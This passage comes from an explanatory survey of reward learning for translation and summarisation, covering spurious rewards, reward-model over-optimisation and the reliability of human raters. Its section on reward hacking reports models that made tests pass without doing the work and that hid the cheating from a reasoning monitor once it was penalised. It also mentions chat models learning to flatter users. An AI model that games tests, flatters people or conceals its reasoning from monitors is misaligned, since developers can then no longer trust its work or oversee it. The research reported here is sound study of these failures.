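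Minimum risk training did best, closing three quarters of the gap to training on references, although Choshen and colleagues had proved that its usual form does not maximise the expected reward. It is less suitable for learning from people because it needs scores for several translations of the same sentence. The best system that used only one score per sentence closed half of the gap.

Exploring more by sampling at a higher temperature moved more correct tokens up from the lowest ranks, so a low rank is not necessarily permanent. But in the new domain, the higher temperature reduced BLEU from 22.62 to 21.58, while a lower one raised it to 23.82. A model that has learned little about the new domain will mostly produce bad translations if it samples less likely outputs more often.

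This reply does not fully explain Choshen's result. The constant reward added 0.01 points in the same-field experiment and 0.41 in Choshen's, and the two studies used different networks and settings. But even a gain of 0.41 points could not account for gains of several points in a new field.

Larger gains are also possible without moving to a new field. *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (Donato, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tested several algorithms on nine translation tasks without such a change. When the systems always picked the most likely next word, REINFORCE barely changed average BLEU, from 25.9 to 25.8, while PPO raised it to 26.4 and the paper's own method, MAD, to 27.8. MAD samples 12 translations of each sentence and normalises their rewards in the way GRPO later did for language models. MAD's gain shrank from 1.9 points to 1.3 when the systems searched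 more thoroughly for the most likely translation, so more computing time during translation could have provided part of the benefit without MAD.

Donato and colleagues also trained systems on different rewards, and each system improved most on the reward it had been given. This is another useful control because, if the score had no influence, changing it would not change what the system learns.

### Random rewards for language models

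*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result, which surprised researchers who train language models on mathematics. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, and replaced the reward based on this check with other rewards. The table shows the resulting gains on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems.

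| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues used GRPO, which compares each output's reward with its group's average, so a constant reward like Choshen's would not have changed the model. Random rewards do change it, but without clipping, the updates would cancel out on average.

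Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping, which limits changes in a token's probability to a fraction of its starting value. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 60% can rise to 72%, but one at 0.01% can rise only to 0.012%. A token that starts above about 83% never reaches its upper limit, because no probability can exceed 100%. Clipping therefore favours behaviour that is already common. For Qwen2.5-Math, that included reasoning in the form of program code, which tended to produce correct answers.

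*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models, by contrast, improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model came out.

This suggested contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems during its earlier training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On a new test that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) addresses why a model that had memorised the answers would not do well from the start. It hypothesises that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

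Some of the gain may also come from how researchers measured the original model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including Shao's, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. If the original model loses points because of an unsuitable prompt or answer format, training that fixes this looks like progress in mathematics. The 13.8-point gain for format alone is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

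*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both clipping and contamination as general explanations. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal and mainly affects entropy, and that stronger models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

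*Exploration vs Exploitation* cites precedents from classical reinforcement learning, including studies of generalisation and of agents that exploit flawed rewards. Choshen's experiment is a closer precedent. It also started from a trained text generator and removed the information from the reward, after which probability concentrated on outputs that were already likely.

Correct rewards improved results on MATH-500 by 7.7 points more than random rewards did, and random rewards could not replace them on the uncontaminated test, so these results do not show that correct rewards are useless for mathematics. The 7.7-point difference is a better estimate of the score's contribution than the full 29.1-point gain, but it applies only to that model, test and training procedure.

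### What the starting model contributes

A strong starting model makes a weak score more useful, because it already samples good outputs. Suppose individual ratings typically miss an output's true quality by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 10,000 samples, an output with a probability of 0.3 appears about 3,000 times, so its average rating is accurate to about 0.005. If the probability is 0.0001, the output appears about once, and its single rating is typically off by the full 0.25. Kiegeland and Kreutzer note that their methods would fail if training started from a random model, because no sampled translation would earn any reward.

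Gains are also harder to attribute when the model starts out strong. If a model can already solve a problem in one style but fails in another, any training that happens to favour the first style will improve its results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses this effect to find out what models could already nearly do, by training them with random rewards. In one experiment, two models trained on identical outputs with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. In another, the training inputs were strings of random tokens, and the effect depended on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before them. Since the rewards contained no information about correctness, any improvement in accuracy had to come from the model and the prompt.

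The starting model also affects whether training leads to exploitation of errors in the score, because a policy cannot learn to exploit an error if it never produces an output that the scorer overrates. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to exploit a faulty reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did.

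## Experiments on what is lost when a stand-in score is optimised

A control experiment can show that a model improved because of the score it was trained on. To find out whether the model became more useful, researchers must judge its outputs in some other way.

### Why the 2015 objective leaves no room for a gap

The 2015 algorithm of Sokolov and colleagues minimises the average loss that users report, so it treats a bad translation as good if the user likes it. The formula contains no separate measure of translation quality that could differ from the reported loss.

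This was a sensible simplification for researchers who wanted to know whether a system can learn from one number per output. It is also nearly true for a system that adapts to one person's taste in wording, but less true for a user who cannot read the source text.

To see what the formula leaves out, write r for the score that training uses, H for the score a person would give, and U for the quality that the developers want. Then

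U = r + (H − r) + (U − H)

Training raises r, but U stays the same if the two differences together fall by as much as r rises, and U falls if they fall by more. Optimisation tends to make them fall. For example, if a hundred translations are equally good and their scores differ only by error, the one with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favour.

The causes of H − r depend on whether r is a fixed formula or a model fitted to people's judgments, so there are three gaps to distinguish. The examples are made up.

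| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric and rater | BLEU prefers "hands him a 10" to "gives him a twenty", and a bilingual reader does not |
| Reward model and rater | A reward model gives its top score to "purse purse twenty please", a kind of output that no rater ever saw |
| Rater and quality wanted | A reader with no German gives five stars to "hands him a 10" |

### BLEU and Google's translation system

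Google's researchers used a large system for an early test of the gap between metric scores and human ratings. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the neural network they built to replace the company's older, phrase-based system. They first trained it on reference translations, with 36 million sentence pairs for English–French, until it stopped improving. They then continued training with a mixture of this method and a policy gradient.

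GLEU is a reward designed for single sentences, on which BLEU works poorly. It counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the reference, then divides by the total number of such runs in the output or in the reference, whichever is larger. The "twist" sentence from the purse example shares 4 runs with its reference. The sentence has 30 runs and the reference 34, so GLEU is 4/34, or 0.12. The correct "gives him a twenty" scores 0.62 and the incorrect "hands him a 10" scores 0.88, so GLEU, like BLEU, can score an incorrect output above a correct one.

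The researchers then asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. Each neural entry in the table combines eight networks.

| English–French system | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | (not applicable) | 4.82 |

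They offer three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value. A rough calculation helps test the first two. The neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based system, and its rating was 0.59 higher. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU should have raised the rating by 0.14. If ratings of two versions of a sentence typically differ by about one point, the average difference over 500 sentences is uncertain by about 0.045, so a gain of 0.14 would probably have been detected. This favours the third explanation, but only weakly, because a point of BLEU may not be worth the same in both comparisons.

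Some of the BLEU gain could also have come from a simpler change to how the program searched for translations. On development data, reinforcement learning raised a single network's BLEU score from 30.3 to 32.0 when the program searched for the most probable translation. When the search also corrected for length and penalised leaving parts of the source untranslated, the gain shrank to 0.8 points, from 31.4 to 32.2. For English–German, single networks gained about 0.4 points on development data and lost 0.07 on the test set.

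The researchers left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data, since they doubted that it improved anything except BLEU.

BLEU and human ratings can also rise together. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), two professional annotators rated a modified reinforcement learning system above an ordinary one, and its BLEU was 1.0 to 1.9 points higher for four languages. The comparison doesn't show what readers gain from optimising BLEU, because both systems used reinforcement learning and the better one also took its word representations from BERT, a pretrained language model.

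### ROUGE and readable summaries

Google's raters noticed no difference, but in summarisation, optimising the metric made the output visibly worse. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used three methods to train networks to summarise news articles, and had people rate 100 summaries from each method for readability and relevance on a scale of 1 to 10.

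| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE as reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The network with the highest ROUGE score produced the worst summaries. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, broke down into fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps." Words that match the reference add as much to the ROUGE score in a fragment as they do in a complete sentence.

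Mixing the two kinds of training lowered ROUGE by 1.3 points but produced the most readable summaries. *A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018) presents the mixture as a way to balance ROUGE against readability. The reference summaries served the same purpose here as the KL penalty later did for language models. Google had also used a mixture, which may be why its translations did not deteriorate.

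Another solution was to prevent the reward from influencing the wording. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), reinforcement learning only selects sentences from the article, and a separate network rewrites them. Human testers preferred the resulting summaries to those of an earlier system for both relevance and readability. The paper leaves the record ROUGE scores of Paulus's pure-ROUGE network out of its comparison because that network's summaries were hard to read.

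### A reward learned from ratings

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) replaced ROUGE with a reward model fitted to 2,500 human ratings of 500 summaries. The model scores a summary against the article, without a reference summary, and its scores correlated with human judgments significantly better than ROUGE did. People also preferred summaries from systems trained on this reward to those from the best existing systems, which were trained on about 287,000 pairs of articles and reference summaries.

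Kreutzer and colleagues had taken the same step for translation a year earlier. Böhm and colleagues also compared the reward model directly with ROUGE, the metric it replaced, and used human judgements rather than ROUGE scores to decide which worked better.

A learned reward has another advantage as systems improve, because ROUGE can separate a bad summary from a passable one but is little help in choosing between two good ones. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often the summary with the higher ROUGE score was also the one a labeller preferred, when both summaries came from the same model. The figure was about 57% for their models trained on references. For the model trained on human feedback, it fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while their reward models still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time.

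### The summarisers that copied

Ziegler and colleagues also trained on human choices instead of ROUGE. They asked labellers to choose summaries that were useful, accurate and understandable on their own, and to mark down information that did not appear in the text. The instructions did not mention copying. After training on 60,000 choices, the summariser copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, although nothing in the network's design favoured copying.

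The table compares this copier with other summarisers on the news articles. The researchers checked accuracy themselves, on 30 articles.

| Summariser | Average ROUGE | Accurate summaries | Labellers who preferred the copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier (60,000 choices) | 28.7 | 29 of 30 | (not applicable) |
| Language model before fine-tuning | 20.6 | 6 of 30 | 91% |
| Trained on references | 31.1 | 19 of 30 | 80% |
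| References first, then choices | 31.6 | 20 of 30 | 74% |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.6 | (not checked) | 40% |
| Human-written references | (not applicable) | (not checked) | 84% |

The last column gives the share of articles on which a majority of three labellers chose the copier. The copier scored worse on ROUGE than the systems trained on references. The labellers preferred it to those systems and to the summaries people had written, but they preferred the article's first three sentences to the copier.

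Labellers may have rewarded copying without meaning to, because they penalised errors. Copied sentences are usually true, while the systems that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. But this does not explain why the labellers rejected human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that what they wanted the model to learn differed from what the labellers judged. Spotting a copied sentence is quick, so a labeller who mainly looked for copying could work fast, and the quality checks failed to catch this.

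The reward model did not cause that problem. It predicted the labellers' choices, and the policy produced what they preferred. More choices of the same kind would have strengthened the policy's tendency to copy. A final evaluation by the same workforce could not expose the fault either, which is why the researchers call such an evaluation "perilous". They noticed the fault only because they could read the articles and disagree with the labellers.

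A year later, Stiennon and colleagues found that the labellers' odd preference was partly justified. Their own, carefully trained labellers also preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the references, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Length explained some of the gap, since the three sentences were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a correction for length. The researchers then read the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which the reference scored at least three points lower. In 13 of them, the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline.

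So for news articles, the labellers may have been right and the references wrong. The Reddit posts are better evidence for Ziegler's conclusion. His labellers preferred the first three sentences of a post to the author's summary 97% of the time, whereas simple copying did badly with Stiennon's labellers. The two research teams filtered the posts differently, but the reversal is large enough to suggest that training and supervision changed what the labellers were judging.

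### Pushing a reward model too far

With better labels, Stiennon and colleagues could study how the reward model's scores differed from labellers' judgements. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, so that each policy moved further from the starting model. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written references.

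At first, people liked the summaries more as the reward rose. Their approval then levelled off and fell, while the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, so it typically made its summaries some 10<sup>108</sup> times as likely as the starting model did. The researchers print samples from an over-optimised policy. For one post, the post's writer had given his own summary, saying that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of quite different posts contain the same misspelled phrases and end with pleas such as "pls halp".

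Tests of the finished reward models suggest that the over-optimised policy produced pleas because its reward model scored them highly. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the size used to train the policy, scored the altered version higher 66% of the time, while one with 6.7 billion did so only about 25% of the time. Many Reddit posts do end by asking for help, so the labellers had reason to like summaries that included such requests, and the policy exaggerated this feature.

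The larger reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, whereas human judges preferred it 76% of the time. The policies learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowers their win rate against the references by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model, so most of the improvement was not due to length.

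For comparison, the researchers optimised ROUGE by a simpler method, best-of-n, which samples n summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. They tried values of n up to 2,048. Both kinds of score can be over-optimised, but quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level for summaries selected using ROUGE than for those selected using the reward models.

The KL penalty keeps the text fluent, but the policy can still be optimised for the wrong goal. When Ziegler and colleagues trained without the penalty on a score for cheerful text, the policy wrote phrases like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" A bug in their code once reversed the sign of the reward but still kept the policy close to natural language. Because labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep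 during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

### Curves for over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because every measurement needs new judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton simulated these judgments, much as the bandit researchers had done with BLEU. They used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard to label about 100,000 comparisons, then fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which was not used to train it.

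They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two simple formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>.

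Best-of-n makes a convenient example because its KL divergence is known to be exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. This example uses made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Samples per prompt (n) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.19 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 |
| 20,000 | 8.90 | 1.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 1.02 |

The proxy score of the chosen sample can only rise as the number of samples, n, grows, because there are more to choose from, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop increasing n. But true quality peaks at about 1,400 samples, and choosing the best of a million by proxy score is hardly better than choosing the best of 16.

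Larger proxies and more labels delayed the decline, and the pattern was regular enough that the coefficients for one proxy size could be predicted from those for others. In this setup, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from the initial policy, so it worked much like stopping the training early. This result may depend on the training settings.

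The design isolates the gap between the reward model and the rater, because the simulated rater is correct by definition. It does not test labellers like those Ziegler used. Real reward models also learn from noisy, inconsistent choices, so the numbers do not apply to them directly.

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that it over-optimises too, sometimes before it has gone through its training data once. That year, Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the starting model produces some worthless output once in a billion samples, and the reward model scores it at 10,000. A policy that produces it 1% of the time gains 100 in average reward for a KL divergence of only about 0.15. The reward models they tested did not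 seem to make errors of this kind, so this failure is only a possibility for now.

### Translation systems tuned to learned metrics

Translation researchers meanwhile replaced BLEU with learned metrics such as BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings to score a translation by comparing it with a reference. When BLEURT is used as a reward, it is a reward model and has the same weaknesses as other reward models.

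*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) trained systems on BLEU and on BLEURT. For Japanese–English, training on BLEURT raised BLEURT from 0.154 to 0.202 and cut BLEU from 28.81 to 20.75. Crowd workers who compared translations without knowing which system had produced them found that the BLEURT-trained systems left out less of the meaning, although a loss of eight BLEU points would normally indicate a serious problem. The results on adequacy were mixed. The study is small, with 50 comparisons per pair of systems, but it shows that a fall in BLEU does not prove over-optimisation.

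Donato and colleagues found a similar trade-off on German–English. When BLEURT was the reward, their system had its highest BLEURT (62.3) and its lowest BLEU (29.5). When the reward was the average of six metrics, BLEU stayed at 32.2 and BLEURT reached 59.9, slightly higher than when BLEU alone was the reward. Nobody rated these translations, so it is unclear which system a reader would choose.

An easier precaution is to train on one learned metric and test on another. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) uses BLEURT as an additional check because it is independent of the reward models used in training. Reinforcement learning scored slightly higher on BLEURT than training on selected data alone, and it scored highest when combined with a search that also used a metric to choose among candidate translations.

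This independence is only partial. Learned metrics are often trained on the same human ratings and start from similar language models, so they can share mistakes. In 2024 Geza Kovacs, Daniel Deutsch and Markus Freitag compared human ratings with metric scores for translations selected with a learned metric. The metric used for selection overestimated the translations' quality, as expected, but other learned metrics did too. People preferred translations selected with several metrics to those selected with one.

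The annual WMT translation competition faced this problem in 2025. Its organisers published a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics and warned that it might favour systems that use such metrics to select their translations. The official ranking would be based on human judgments. Tencent, which had trained its Hunyuan translation models with a learned metric as part of their reward, reported first place in 30 of 31 language pairs on the preliminary scores. In the human evaluation, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro led most consistently. This is consistent with metric gaming but does not prove it, because the two systems differ in size and almost everything else. A controlled test would compare human ratings of the same system before and after such training, as Google did in 2016.

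### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking occurs when a language model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. Many recent cases come from programming, where the reward often depends on passing automatic tests. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without solving the general problem. In March 2025 researchers at OpenAI described a model in training that learned to make tests pass without doing the work, for instance by ending the program before the tests could fail. A second model caught many of these cases by reading the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised suspicious reasoning, the first model still cheated in some cases, but its written reasoning no longer showed it.

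Here the gap is again between metric and rater. A test suite is a fixed procedure, like ROUGE, and a model can pass it with code that a programmer would reject on reading. Tests are much harder to satisfy by accident than ROUGE, but a strong model is also better at finding ways around them. Chat models that learn from users' ratings have the opposite problem, since they can learn to flatter users who like being flattered, and the fault then lies in the raters' preferences.

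### Which gaps the bandit papers had identified

At the end of their 2015 paper, Sokolov and colleagues doubted that BLEU for single sentences was the best feedback. They proposed using ratings on a scale instead, or the number of corrections a person needs to make to a translation. They did not yet have evidence of what would be lost by optimising a metric such as BLEU, which came later from the human raters in Google's and Paulus's experiments.

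In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature to guard against differences between the reward model's scores and raters' judgments, but they did not measure how quality changes as a policy moves further from its starting point. Stiennon's and Gao's curves show this change.

The bandit experiments mostly leave out the difference between what raters prefer and the quality wanted. Riezler warned of misdirected feedback, but none of the simulated raters consistently preferred the worse translation, and the 2015 objective cannot represent a rater who does. This was defensible in the main application, because the user giving feedback was also the customer. Ziegler's labellers were judging on someone else's behalf, and the researchers who hired them could see that the labellers' preferences differed from their own. Böhm and colleagues had suggested a test that depends less on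 anyone's opinion of a summary, in which people read the summary instead of the article and then answer questions about what happened.

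## Studies of human raters

People who give feedback often disagree with one another and sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments. In 2018, researchers at Heidelberg tested whether ratings or pairwise preferences were more consistent, and which trained a better translation system. Ratings did slightly better. A year later, OpenAI's researchers asked people to choose between outputs instead of rating them, and most developers of language models now do the same.

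### Ratings and preferences for the same translations

Kreutzer and colleagues translated German sentences from TED talks with two systems, one trained on general text and one adapted to talks. They kept 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but very different in quality according to an automatic score. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen judged the pairs. The researchers showed 200 of the translations twice to check whether raters were consistent.

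Heidelberg University's published data set, *HumanMT*, has a column for each rater. If every student finished, they gave about 16,000 ratings and 7,000 preferences, so each of the "800 ratings" the study is known for is an average of ratings from up to sixteen people.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

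α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

For ratings, D<sub>o</sub> is the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same translation, and D<sub>e</sub> is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

Suppose one rater gives three translations a 3, a 4 and a 5, and a stricter rater gives them a 1, a 2 and a 3. The two always differ by 2 points, so D<sub>o</sub> is 4. D<sub>e</sub> for these six ratings is also 4, so alpha is 0, even though both raters put the translations in the same order. Standardising subtracts each rater's average from their ratings and divides the result by that rater's standard deviation. Both sets of ratings then become −1, 0 and 1, and alpha rises to 1. Pairwise preferences can't be corrected this way because they have no rating scale.

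| Judgments | Alpha between raters | Alpha for the same rater, repeated items |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, as given | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardised, 8 most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Ratings, standardised, most disputed items removed | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Preferences, as given | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Preferences, 5 most self-consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |
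| Preferences, most disputed items removed | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Before any correction, ratings and pairwise preferences were about equally reliable. Individual raters seemed more consistent when comparing pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few people. On Heidelberg University's blog, Riezler reports that ratings were more reliable, contrary to common belief. That is true after standardisation and the removal of inconsistent raters (0.51 against 0.39), but the researchers used a different cut-off for each group. When they removed disputed items instead, preferences were more reliable.

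The raters found comparing pairs of translations slightly easier than rating single ones, scoring the tasks 5.7 and 4.8 for ease on a ten-point scale. Everyone preferred "I gave my usual talk" to "I thought my usual talk". They disagreed over two translations that differed in little more than whether pension plans offered people "something" or "anything" between two and 59 funds. One of the most disputed ratings was for "Find out how you would survive". The system had translated the first of two German sentences well but left out the second, and raters had to decide how much the omission mattered.

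### From judgments to a better translation system

Kreutzer's group then fitted one reward estimator to the standardised, averaged ratings and another to the preferences, using the Bradley-Terry loss for the latter. To prevent overfitting, they added 90,000 translations of general text, scored automatically with BLEU, and drew about four in five training batches from these.

They tested the estimators on 1,314 other translations by correlating the estimated rewards with translation edit rate (TER), the number of edits needed to turn a translation into its reference, divided by the reference's length. A good estimator gives high rewards to translations that need few edits, so a more negative correlation is better. They then used the estimated rewards to train the translation system, which started at 27.0 BLEU.

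| Source of feedback | Correlation with TER, ratings | Correlation with TER, pairs | BLEU, ratings | BLEU, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters | −0.22 | −0.13 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Self-consistent raters | −0.23 | −0.13 | 28.1 | (not reported) |
| Simulated rater (BLEU) | −0.26 | −0.13 | 28.2 | 27.8 |

Ratings gave better results than pairwise comparisons, and Kreutzer and colleagues connect this with the reliability of standardised ratings. But ratings also gave better results when all the feedback was consistent feedback from a program, so unreliable raters cannot be the main reason that pairwise comparisons did worse.

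The form of the data is a more likely reason. The estimator for ratings learned from 800 separate scores, while the estimator for pairs learned from 400 pairs. The formula for simulated preferences also understated differences in quality, so a translation with a BLEU of 0.4 counted as better than one with 0.2 only 55% of the time. The researchers probably applied the same formula to the 90,000 extra translations when they trained the estimator for pairs.

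The table also suggests that noise in the ratings did little harm, since the system trained on human ratings scored within 0.1 BLEU of the one trained on simulated ratings. The small number of rated translations mattered far more. When a program scored every translation the system sampled, so that no estimator was needed, the system reached 32.5 BLEU. Training directly on the 800 logged ratings, without an estimator, brought it only to 27.5.

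Two gaps weaken the study's conclusion that a small number of human ratings can improve a translation system. The researchers did not report an estimator trained only on the 90,000 BLEU-scored translations, so it is unclear how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the human ratings. They also evaluated the final translations only with automatic scores, not human judgments.

### Why removing inconsistent raters made no difference

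Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters nearly doubled the agreement between raters but did not improve the translations. The reason is probably that the estimator learned from averages. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use for tests and panels of judges, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Removing eight of the sixteen raters raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.51, but the reliability of the average rating rose only from 0.86 to 0.89, because averaging over fewer raters offset most of the gain in agreement.

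For preferences, going from fourteen raters to five lowers the reliability of the average from 0.81 to 0.76. This is an approximation, because the formula assumes that raters differ by random error, but it fits the results. After filtering, the estimator for ratings improved slightly and the estimator for preferences became slightly worse.

### Why OpenAI chose comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10 in an early version of their project. They report that labellers found it difficult to give consistent numbers, and that two good labellers would often use the scale differently, so the numbers needed adjusting. If most outputs deserved a 7 or an 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks by typing one of those scores. Ratings also drifted, because labellers adjusted their standards as the model changed.

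These problems were much smaller at Heidelberg because the students all judged the same fixed set of translations, so a low average meant a strict rater. Workers on a labelling platform see different outputs, and one whose average is low may only have been given poor ones. Standardising each batch of ratings separately can even hide progress, because both batches end up with an average of zero even if the average quality of outputs rose from 5 to 7 between them.

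Ziegler's group also tested both formats on artificial tasks and found comparisons "almost as useful" as numerical ratings, which agrees with Heidelberg's simulations, where ratings had the advantage. The two groups disagreed more about whether developers can collect good ratings as the raters and the model change than about how much information a good rating contains.

The tasks also differ in the effort they require. Sokolov and colleagues assumed that two translations take twice the effort of one, which is probably too high if only reading time counts. If the source sentence and each translation are 30 words long, a second translation increases the reading from 60 words to 90, or by half. If a Reddit post is 500 words long and each summary is 40, a second summary adds only 7%. A comparison therefore adds proportionally much less work for summaries than for translations, which is why Ziegler's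 group offered four summaries at a time.

### Training the labellers

Ambiguity remained a problem, and even the paper's authors agreed on the best of four outputs only about 60% of the time, where random choice would give 25%. One summary may be accurate but incomplete and another complete but clumsy, and even careful judges weigh these faults differently. The hired labellers agreed less often. The appendix gives their agreement with one another as 38% for cheerful continuations and 46% for Reddit summaries, but the main text gives the same figures for their agreement with the authors.

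Stiennon and colleagues did much more to train and supervise their labellers. New labellers went through paid training that showed them, for some comparisons, which summary the researchers had preferred and why. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest labellers.

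Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one subset of the comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time, ranging from 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best labellers on the easiest.

We can compare these figures with the ones from Heidelberg by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Two labellers who agree on 72% of choices between two summaries would score (72 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.44.

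| Judges | Task | Raw agreement | Agreement above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Kreutzer and colleagues) | Rate a translation | (not applicable) | 0.23 |
| Students (Kreutzer and colleagues) | Choose between two translations | (not reported) | 0.24 |
| Labellers (Ziegler and colleagues) | Choose the best of four summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
| Authors (Ziegler and colleagues) | Choose the best of four summaries | 61% | 0.48 |
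| Labellers (Stiennon and colleagues) | Choose between two summaries | 72% | 0.44 |
| Researchers (Stiennon and colleagues) | Choose between two summaries | 73% | 0.46 |

The Heidelberg figures are alphas, and the tasks differ in difficulty, so small differences between the figures mean nothing. In both kinds of research, agreement is about 0.25 among people with little training, whatever the format, and about 0.45 among trained labellers and researchers. Training probably affects agreement more than the choice between ratings and comparisons does.

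It also changes what the labels represent. Stiennon's group defined a good summary by their own judgment and taught labellers to share it, whereas the Heidelberg students received only a one-sentence task and a scale. When Stiennon's researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Many disagreements were evidently not fixed differences in taste, although people may also give way when they talk a case over. The researchers warn that their own labels would be a poor standard for tasks on which social groups disagree.

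### Filtering labels and collecting more of them

Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering the training data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than others but still better than none, and leaving out workers with poor agreement did not help. This matches the Heidelberg result. Labellers' skill may still matter, because dismissing a weak labeller frees money for better labels, which deleting labels already paid for does not.

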